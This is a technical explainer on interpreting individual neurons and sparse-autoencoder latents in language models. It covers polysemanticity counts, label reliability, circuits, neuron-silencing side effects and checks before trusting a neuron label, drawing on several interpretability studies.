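Anders made an early measurement of this kind in January 2024, on a two-layer language model with 33 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a collection of generated children's stories in simple language. The SAE had 32,768 latents, about 30 of them active per token, and reconstructed the activations of the second layer's MLP block. On a few test stories, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss by about 25%, compared with 115% for switching the block off, so the SAE captured much, but not all, of what the block does.

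Anders assigned each latent to its strongest neuron, no matter how small that neuron's lead, and plotted how many latents each neuron was assigned. Many neurons were assigned only a handful, some were assigned hundreds, and neuron 703 was assigned 475.

To judge that number, we need the width of the layer. The post *sparse mlp distillation* describes a substitute for the same block that has 16,384 units, four times as many as the original. The block therefore has 4,096 neurons, and the mean count is 32,768/4,096 = 8.

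| | Chance | TinyStories layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean count | 8 | 8 |
| Count of the fullest neuron | About 20 | At least 475 |
| Variance / mean | 1 | At least 6.6 |

The lower bound on the ratio comes from neuron 703 alone. Its distance from the mean is 467, so it adds 467²/4,096, or about 53, to the variance, and 53 is 6.6 times the mean. This neuron also leads for 1.4% of latents, nearly as many as the 2% that the fullest 41 neurons together would lead for by chance.

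Chance assignment can't explain this histogram. But the baseline assumes that latents are separate features and that every neuron is equally likely to lead. Either assumption could be false even if neuron 703 encodes a typical number of features.

### Duplicates and rare latents

Duplicate latents are one possible explanation. If every latent had g copies on the same neuron, chance would give a variance-to-mean ratio of g instead of 1. Neuron 703 would need about 24 copies of each latent to turn a chance maximum of 20 into 475. But *sparse mlp distillation* found much less duplication in this block. In one version of the substitute, units came in pairs or triplets that imitated the same original neuron.

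Feature splitting is harder to rule out. Anders labelled about 150 of neuron 703's latents from their top examples and found many extremely specific. Several fired on "Once upon a time" and many others on "The moral of the story". Other groups of latents fired on excitement, on verbs ending in "-ing" and on objects in a fixed context.

Suppose each such family contained ten latents and we merged each family into one feature. Neuron 703 would then have about 48 features, while the rest of the layer would average 0.8 per neuron. If features were spread by chance, the fullest neuron would have five or six. Splitting that affects all neurons equally would therefore still leave neuron 703 far above chance. Splitting could explain the result only if the SAE divides the features on neuron 703 much more finely than those elsewhere, which Anders did not test.

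Very rare latents might also inflate the count, since some fire so seldom that they may be leftovers of training. Anders counted a latent as rare if it fired less than once per 1,000 tokens, and found that about half of the 475 latents were rare. Without them, roughly 240 would remain, still about twelve times the chance maximum for the full list.

### Leading by a hair

The most serious alternative is that neuron 703 leads for hundreds of latents but contributes very little to most of them. In a direction whose 4,096 entries are independent and normally distributed, the largest entry typically holds only 0.35% of the squared weight. Because some neuron has to lead for each latent, a small advantage is enough for one neuron to lead often.

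Suppose all the latents were random directions, except that one neuron's entries were 1.5 times the usual size, perhaps because its activations are larger. That neuron would lead for more than 400 of the 32,768 latents, so it would look like neuron 703 even though it encoded no features.

Real latents are not random directions, so this doesn't show what happened in the TinyStories model, but Anders's labels give some reason for concern. The latents with the largest activations were fairly easy to label, but little of their weight was on neuron 703. The latents that pointed most strongly towards neuron 703 were harder to interpret. Anders describes this as a very qualitative impression, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the neuron represented hundreds of clear features.

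Anders followed an analysis by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and reported a very similar pattern in how latents spread their weight. Nanda trained an SAE on a one-layer language model with 2,048 neurons and measured how much of each latent's squared weight fell on its largest entries. He left out latents that fired less than once in 10,000 tokens.

| Weight on the largest entries | Share of latents |
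|---|---|
| Ten largest hold less than 35% | 92.1% |
| Largest holds more than 35%, next nine less than 10% | 3.9% |
| Anything else | 4.0% |

So for more than 90% of latents, the strongest-neuron rule assigns the whole latent to one neuron even though at least 65% of its weight lies outside its top ten neurons. Individual neurons still matter somewhat, because almost every latent had a few entries larger than we would expect in a random direction. Nanda also said that the true features may use fewer neurons and that the SAE may add noise to their directions.

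The choice of weights can also change the result a lot, as Nanda's SAE shows. About 60% of its latents were the very rare ones, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction, while their decoder directions varied widely. A strongest-neuron count based on encoders could therefore put more than half of all the latents on a single neuron, while a count based on decoders, as in Anders's histogram, would spread them across many neurons.

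A second histogram would show how much of neuron 703's lead comes from crowding rather than scale. We could rescale each neuron by the typical size of its activations, then count a latent only if its largest entry holds at least, say, 10% of the squared weight. If neuron 703 still had the largest entry for hundreds of latents, that would be good evidence that it is crowded. If its count dropped to about that of other neurons, the first histogram would mainly have measured its scale.

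### Comparing layers at different depths

Results seem to conflict on whether neurons become more or less polysemantic with depth. Gupta and Kumar used their Polysemanticity Index to compare the last two stages of ResNet-50, called layer 3 and layer 4. The median neuron in layer 4 scored higher than three quarters of the neurons in layer 3. In the language model Gemma 3 4B, however, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neuron-aligned latents account for almost none of a transcoder's activations in early layers and more than half from the middle of the model onwards, which suggests that later neurons are less polysemantic.

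The Polysemanticity Index multiplies three scores, which measure how well a neuron's clusters separate, how well they match labelled classes and how easy they are to name. It is therefore not a feature count. A neuron that scores 0.9 on all three has an index of 0.73. If its clusters separate and match classes just as well but have no clear names, the naming score falls to the chance level of 0.5 and the index falls to 0.41.

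This could favour later layers regardless of their counts. High-scoring neurons in layer 3 tend to respond to textures and patterns, such as fur, stripes or latticework, and those in layer 4 to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings. Object parts like these are easier to name than textures and closer to the labelled classes. The method also crops each patch to the area of the image that can affect the neuron, which is larger in later layers, so the patches given to CLIP show more of an object. The naming score is also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar recomputed it for 200 neurons with a different text encoder, the new scores correlated with the originals at only about 0.21.

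The share of neuron-aligned latents doesn't measure the number of features either, because a neuron-aligned latent can inherit its neuron's mixture of meanings, as the latent for "red" and "transparent" did. Both measures can rise with depth while the feature count falls, as an example with two invented neurons shows.

| | Early neuron | Late neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 100 weak ones | 2 strong ones |
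| Top examples | No clear clusters | Two clusters that are easy to name |
| Polysemanticity Index | Low | High |
| Neuron-aligned latent | Unlikely | Likely, possibly with both features mixed |

So the two results need not conflict, and they also concern different kinds of data, one images and the other text. The invented early neuron resembles the neurons that probing found in early language-model layers, which each respond to a huge variety of word sequences. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic and therefore less useful for a transcoder to copy, but they add that the share in early layers varies with the transcoder's starting weights and training.

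The choice of tool can matter a lot, as the TinyStories block shows. When the substitute used ReLU units, 29% of them closely matched the output direction of an original neuron, or slightly more than one per neuron. *Sparse mlp distillation* reports that the share was 70% with GELU units. In the comments on the post, a reader who had trained similar substitutes for a four-layer model reported that units copying original neurons almost disappeared as the sparsity penalty increased. A difference between two layers therefore means little unless the tools had comparable settings in both.

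How uneven a layer looks also depends on whether we take the share of latents or the share of activations. The table gives Shabalin and Piotrowski's figures for four sizes of Gemma 3, each measured two thirds of the way through the model with a transcoder of 262,000 latents. The last column is the number of aligned latents divided by the number of neurons in the layer.

| Model | Share of latents | Share of activations | Aligned latents per neuron |
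|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 2.2 |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 2.3 |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 2.7 |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 4.5 |

Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the rising share of latents to the larger models having more neurons while the transcoder stays the same size. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of aligned latents per neuron also doubles. Without a histogram, we can't tell whether most neurons in the largest model have four or five aligned latents or a minority have dozens.

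A single method can suggest both that polysemanticity falls with depth and that it rises. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) tested the neurons of an eight-layer language model against a list of labelled concepts. Later layers had more neurons that were selective for some concept, which could mean less polysemanticity. But the gap between a neuron's scores for its best and second-best concepts shrank from 0.135 in layer 2 to 0.068 in layer 8, which could mean more. Both results can hold if later neurons detect their best concept well and a second one nearly as well. Neither measure gives the number of concepts per neuron.

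### A trend that disappeared

A smooth trend across layers can also come entirely from the experimental setup. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) withdrew such a result from an earlier version of the paper. They had trained a six-layer Mamba model, which reads a sequence by updating a running state, on about 21 years of daily stock-market data. They then trained an SAE on each layer and tested whether its latents distinguished rising, falling and sideways markets.

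They measured how active each latent was in the three kinds of market, turned the activity into shares p₁, p₂ and p₃, and computed

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃) / ln 3

H is 0 for a latent active in only one kind of market and 1 for a latent equally active in all three. A latent counted as polysemantic if H was above 0.7 and monosemantic if it was below 0.3. The earlier version reported a progression from 251 polysemantic latents in layer 1 to 66 monosemantic ones in layer 5.

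The labels had leaked into the model. Three of its inputs were used to define the market labels, and the model was also trained to predict those labels through an additional output. The trend disappeared after Roy and colleagues removed the three inputs and the additional output, restricted the companies to those that would have been on the list at the time, and added tests with labels computed from data that the model never received.

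| Layer | Active latents | Polysemantic | Monosemantic | Mean H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 68 | 0 | 0.965 |
| 1 | 67 | 67 | 0 | 0.968 |
| 2 | 68 | 65 | 0 | 0.952 |
| 3 | 69 | 67 | 0 | 0.956 |
| 4 | 69 | 68 | 1 | 0.944 |
| 5 | 67 | 64 | 0 | 0.945 |

The most revealing control was a Mamba model with random, untrained weights. In the original setup, a classifier using the SAE's latents identified the market type with an F1 of 1.00. After the corrections it scored 0.398, and the same procedure on the untrained model scored 0.364, so most of the remaining performance did not require training the Mamba model. A similar control for any comparison across depth is to run the complete counting procedure on an untrained copy of the network.

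Roy and colleagues also attribute the trend to the thresholds. A latent with 73% of its activity in one kind of market and the rest split evenly has an H of about 0.7, so a tiny change can move it out of the polysemantic group. A latent needs about 92% of its activity in one kind of market to count as monosemantic. They now rely on continuous measures, including the mean of H. But the corrected results also show no trend under the old categories, which suggests that the trend was due more to the leak than to the thresholds.

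The earlier version also compared raw numbers of latents in layers with very different totals. Layer 1 had 312 active latents and layer 4 had 66, so the number of polysemantic latents would have fallen even if their share had stayed the same.

The corrected values of H still don't measure how many features a latent has. A latent that tracks trading volume but not the direction of the market would be about equally active in all three kinds of market, so its H would be close to 1. It would be classified as polysemantic, although it has only one feature.

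## What the count means for reading behaviour from single neurons

People label a neuron with a short description, such as "chess terms", and then use its activation to infer what a model is processing. How often this inference is right depends on what else makes the neuron fire. For example, a hypothetical neuron with a feature count of three fires whenever one of its features occurs, and the features never occur together.

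| Feature | Frequency | Firings per million tokens | Share of firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess terms | 1 in 2,000 tokens | 500 | 7.7% |
| Baking ingredients | 1 in 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 15.4% |
| Dates | 1 in 200 tokens | 5,000 | 76.9% |

If we label this neuron "chess terms", we are right for 500 of its 6,500 firings, or 7.7%. If we label it "dates", we are right 76.9% of the time. For c features that never occur together, the label for feature i is right for a share

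pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_c)

of the firings, where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i. The frequencies therefore matter as much as the number of features. With three equally common features, any label is right a third of the time. A neuron for dates and 100 other features that each occur once per million tokens has a count of 101, yet the label "dates" is right 98% of the time.

Labelling a neuron from its top-activating examples can easily produce a misleading label. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 to 10 on chess terms, 3 to 5 on baking ingredients, and 1 to 3 on dates. The top-activating examples will all concern chess, but the label "chess terms" will be correct only when the activation is above 6.

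The frequencies also depend on the text. On a chess forum where one token in ten is a chess term and the other frequencies stay the same, the chess label is right for 94% of firings. On ordinary text, a chess term is 154 times as likely when the neuron fires as on a random token, which could help someone choose which texts to read, but 12 out of 13 alarms based on this neuron would be false.

### What silencing a neuron disturbs

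Suppose we set this neuron's activation to zero to stop the model from using chess terms. The change affects 6,500 tokens per million, and 6,000 of them are unrelated to chess. If we weight each firing by its typical activation (9 for chess, 4 for baking and 2 for dates), chess accounts for only 24% of the activation we remove.

Silencing one neuron may also fail to remove the feature. If the model spreads a feature for chess terms evenly over four neurons, silencing one removes only a quarter of the signal. Silencing all four removes all of it, but if each neuron has a count of three, this also disturbs up to eight other features.

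The side effects can be hard to detect. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 27B impossible puzzles and had the user reject its answers, which often led to replies that expressed distress. They identified 41 neurons that seemed to contribute to this and multiplied their output weights by −4, which reversed and amplified each neuron's contribution. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average distress rating fell from 5.1 to 3.9, and the share of conversations rated 5 or higher fell from 66% to 31%. Scores on MMLU, which tests general knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, did not change to three decimal places.

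The edit was therefore specific enough to leave general question answering intact. But one of the identified neurons responds to apologies in ordinary text, and neither benchmark tests whether the model can still apologise normally. A broad benchmark can miss damage to a feature that its questions rarely involve.

### One weight for 25 pairs of features

A high count also makes the connections between neurons harder to read. In a transformer, an MLP neuron can affect a later one through the residual stream. If we ignore attention and normalisation, the weight between them is the inner product of the earlier neuron's output weights and the later neuron's input weights. With five features on each neuron, this one weight applies to 25 pairs of features, and a path through three such neurons covers 125 combinations.

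The weight between two neurons can't have a different value for each pair of features they represent, so the network has to use other neurons to correct its effect. Suppose neuron A responds to cats and cars, and neuron B responds only to cats. A later neuron for vehicles receives A's activation with weight 1 and B's with weight −1, so B's activation offsets A's response to cats.

| Input | A | B | Input to the vehicle neuron |
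|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The network handles both inputs correctly, but each weight is misleading on its own. Cats have no net effect on the vehicle neuron. If we had labelled A "cats", the positive weight would suggest that cats excite the vehicle neuron. The negative weight from B would suggest that cats inhibit it.

The ambiguity is smaller for a particular input. If only one of the earlier neuron's five features is present, 5 of the 25 pairs remain possible. This is one reason to trace how neurons interact on specific inputs instead of reading the weights alone.

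### Small circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a set of model components that together produce a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the circuits for some behaviours need very few neurons. If features were spread thinly over all neurons, we would expect even a simple behaviour to need a large share of them.

They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent". The model gives every possible next word a score, and they measured the gap between the scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms, here "are" and "is". To rank the neurons, they multiplied the difference in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly that activation affects the gap. They then kept the highest-ranked neurons active and set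 all others to their average activations. The result is the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit − gap with no neurons) / (gap in the full model − gap with no neurons)

Here "no neurons" means every neuron is set to its average activation. If the gap is 4 in the full model, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0 with no neurons, faithfulness is 0.95. A second test sets the circuit's neurons to their average activations and leaves the other neurons unchanged. If the gap then falls close to 0, the circuit contains nearly everything that matters for the task.

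With about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, the circuits came close to a perfect score on both tests. Circuits built from SAE latents were about the same size. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the outputs of the MLP block, which have no privileged basis. Switching to the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Neurons in a small circuit can still have many features. A neuron with a hundred features can belong to the agreement circuit if grammatical number is the only one of them that varies between the sentences being compared. The connections are also less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

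Their other main example tests whether people can read such a circuit. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first identify the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, 257 neurons contributed strongly to the answer. The researchers used automatically generated descriptions of these neurons to pick out 23 whose descriptions were particularly meaningful. These formed six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital and saying Austin.

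They then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen factor. This changed the model's top prediction for every group except "states". Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. These results support the group labels, but the descriptions of individual neurons fit less well. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one neuron in the Austin group is described as "words ending in 'un'". The explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons, which make up 91% of the circuit.

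One neuron did have a consistent effect across 50 such questions. Its description was "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", and changing its activation usually made the model answer with the state instead of the capital. We can use this neuron to predict and control answers to this kind of question, but we don't know what it does in other text.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways to group neurons and describe the groups.

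### Keeping only the most active neurons

Another way to make neurons easier to read is to ignore their weaker activations. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) kept the ten most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. They compared these neurons with learned latents in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

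For the automatic score, a language model summarises the texts that activate a neuron or latent, then uses the summary to predict which new texts will activate it. A perfect score is 1. In the human test, one of the researchers looked at the ten texts that most activated each of 50 neurons or latents, without knowing which method they came from.

| Units | Automatic score | Variance of MLP output explained | Judged uninterpretable, out of 50 |
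|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 0.710 | 100% | 36 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.772 | 16% | 32 |
| SAE latents | 0.782 | 70% | 35 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | 64% | 23 |
| Neurons in an untrained model | 0.679 | – | – |

The thresholded neurons score almost as well as the SAE latents, but the automatic score is a weak test, since an untrained model scores only 0.10 below the SAE and 0.03 below the unthresholded neurons. In the human test, about two thirds of the thresholded neurons had no clear pattern, so their similarity to SAE latents partly reflects that many SAE latents are hard to read too. With one annotator and 50 units per method, the difference between 32 and 35 is too small to show that either method is better.

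Thresholding also leaves out most of what the layer does, as measured by variance in the MLP block's output. The ten most active neurons explain only 16% of that variance.

However, variance may not be the best measure, because some of it could have little effect on the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by replacing MLP blocks with their most active neurons, treating each sign of the activation as a separate unit. This replacement worked badly on its own. They then added a trained linear correction, a matrix that transforms the combined output of the remaining neurons.

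With this correction, the model's next-token predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLP output more accurately. This result held across several models and suggests that transcoders use some of their capacity for details that have little effect on the predictions.

The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because the researchers trained the correction partly to match the original predictions. The correction also acts on the whole output, so good predictions don't show that each neuron has a simple meaning. Google's public transcoders for Gemma did better than neurons on a measure of how completely a traced circuit explains a prediction, when both used between 10 and 100 active units per token.

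### Addition in Llama 3.1 8B

Arithmetic is a good test of whether we can read neurons, because we can record how each neuron responds to every pair of numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht et al., 2026) traced much of the addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. These neurons' activations repeat as the numbers increase, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. Setting all 28 to zero reduced addition accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%.

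Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same mechanism in a public transcoder. They found 87 latents that affect the part of the layer's output used for addition. Of these, 63 closely match one of the neurons, and the other 24 match less well.

| What they removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 63 neuron-aligned latents | 75.2% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |

Removing the 24 less aligned latents alone had no noticeable effect, so the researchers regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing them together with the other 63 lowered accuracy by a further 45 percentage points, which suggests the two groups can partly compensate for each other. A latent or neuron that seems unimportant when we silence it alone may therefore matter once we silence others too.

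We can read these neurons because each responds in a regular way to the numbers in the problem. But a neuron with a period of 10 responds the same way to 7, 17 and 27, so we need several neurons to work out which number the model is using, and the right label for any one of them describes its contribution to the addition, not the answer.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found similarly regular neurons for line length. They wrapped passages from *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of fixed width and measured how activations in Gemma 3 4B changed with position in the line. In one layer, seven of the eight transcoder latents with the clearest peaks closely followed the response of a single neuron. These measurements don't show whether the neurons also respond to anything else.

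### When no single neuron has the meaning

The main evidence against trusting labels is that neurons did worse than transcoder latents in the sorting test once it included weaker activations. Likewise, the chess label is right only at high activations. A circuit can still include such a neuron at a moderate activation, where a label based on its top examples may be wrong.

The case of "red" in Gemma 3 4B, described earlier, shows how a model can use several polysemantic neurons together. In a simplified version, each of the three neurons fires on two inputs.

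| Input | Neuron 5039 | Neuron 7405 | Neuron 10102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| "transparent" | Fires | – | – |
| Another colour | – | Fires | – |
| "ted" | – | – | Fires |

If we see only one neuron fire, two inputs are possible, but if we see any two fire, the input must be "red". If we labelled the neurons separately, we might think the model was considering transparency. Silencing neuron 5039 to remove "red" would also affect "transparent".

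In the real model, when a transcoder latent for "red" is active, the neuron's activations form a cluster separate from its unrelated activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this only preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve some polysemanticity by combining neurons, because they studied a single simple prompt.

Models with more neurons may need fewer of these combinations. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. Each layer has about 90,000 expert neurons, compared with 10,240 neurons per layer in Gemma 3 4B. In the earlier test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the top example of the best neuron for each phrase contained that phrase 20.1% of the time for these expert neurons and 0.0% of the time for Gemma 3 4B. This is only one model, and its training also differs, but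 the result suggests that conclusions from older models with smaller layers may not apply to current ones.

### Reading a neuron by its range of activation

If different features produce different activations, we can label parts of a neuron's activation range instead of the whole neuron. For the chess neuron, we would label activations of 8 to 10 as chess, 3 to 5 as baking and 1 to 3 as dates. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* tests this approach on texts labelled by topic or emotion.

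For each concept, the method calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's activation on texts with that label. It assigns the concept the range

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

which contains about 98.8% of the activations if they follow a normal distribution. To remove the concept, the researchers set an activation to zero only when it fell within this range. They compared this with setting the same neurons to zero on every input. In both cases, they used the neurons with the highest activations for the concept, which made up 50% of a late layer in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama-3.2-3B.

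The table gives the change in classification accuracy in percentage points. A good intervention lowers accuracy on the target concept without changing accuracy on the other concepts.

| Model and task | Target, whole neurons | Others, whole neurons | Target, ranges | Others, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia categories | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
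| Llama, news topics | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia categories | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

Using ranges removed the target concept almost as well as silencing whole neurons and did less damage to other concepts. It also preserved more of Llama's general ability. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 7.0 to about 12 with whole neurons silenced, but only to about 8 with ranges.

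The remaining damage is large in Llama, where accuracy on other concepts fell by 48 to 66 points across the three tasks. Overlapping ranges are a likely reason. If two concepts have normally distributed activations with the same standard deviation, we can calculate what fraction of one concept's activations falls within the other's range.

| Distance between the means | Share of the other concept's activations in the range |
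|---|---|
| 1σ | 93% |
| 2σ | 69% |
| 3σ | 31% |
| 5σ | 0.6% |

The intervention can therefore remove most of the other concept's activations even when the means clearly differ. A narrower range would remove fewer of them, but also fewer of the target concept's.

Accuracy can also understate the damage. For GPT-2 on news topics, accuracy on other topics fell less with ranges than with whole neurons, but the probability the model gave to the correct answer on those topics fell more, by 22 points compared with 16.

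The results may not carry over to MLP neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* uses "neuron" to mean a component of a layer's hidden state, which has no privileged basis. For each concept, the activations of these components roughly follow a bell curve. But in gated MLP neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most activations are close to zero and a few are very large. The method also relies on labelled classes. If an unlabelled concept produces activations in the same range, the intervention will remove it too, and the accuracy scores may not reveal this.

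### Checks before trusting a label

Barez and colleagues describe conditions, each needing its own test, for calling a neuron a "blue" neuron. Its activation should be large whenever the word "blue" appears and close to zero otherwise, and changing the activation should shift the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts.

Top-activating examples can't show that a neuron is inactive on other inputs. To test this, we can draw a random sample of its firings from ordinary text and count how many fit the label. If all 29 firings in a sample fit, we can be 95% confident that the label fits at least 90% of the neuron's firings on such text. Ideally, we would repeat this for several ranges of activation, and separately for positive and negative activations, using the kind of text where we plan to rely on the label. For our invented neuron, even a few random firings would probably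 reveal the dates.

We also need to find examples of the concept without using the neuron, then check how often the neuron fires on them. A neuron labelled "chess" can be active only on chess terms and still fire on just 10% of them, so we couldn't conclude that a text contains no chess because the neuron didn't fire.

To test the neuron's effect, we can change its activation and measure the model's behaviour both on inputs containing the labelled concept and on a random sample of other inputs that activate it. Making an equally large change to a similarly active neuron helps show whether the effect is specific to the first. If the behaviour doesn't change, other neurons may be compensating, as the addition latents seemed to do, so we should also test the neuron as part of a group.

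The sample size should depend on how serious a mistake would be. A sample of 29 firings has a 75% chance of missing a feature that accounts for 1% of a neuron's firings. To have a 95% chance of seeing such a feature at least once, we need 299 firings.
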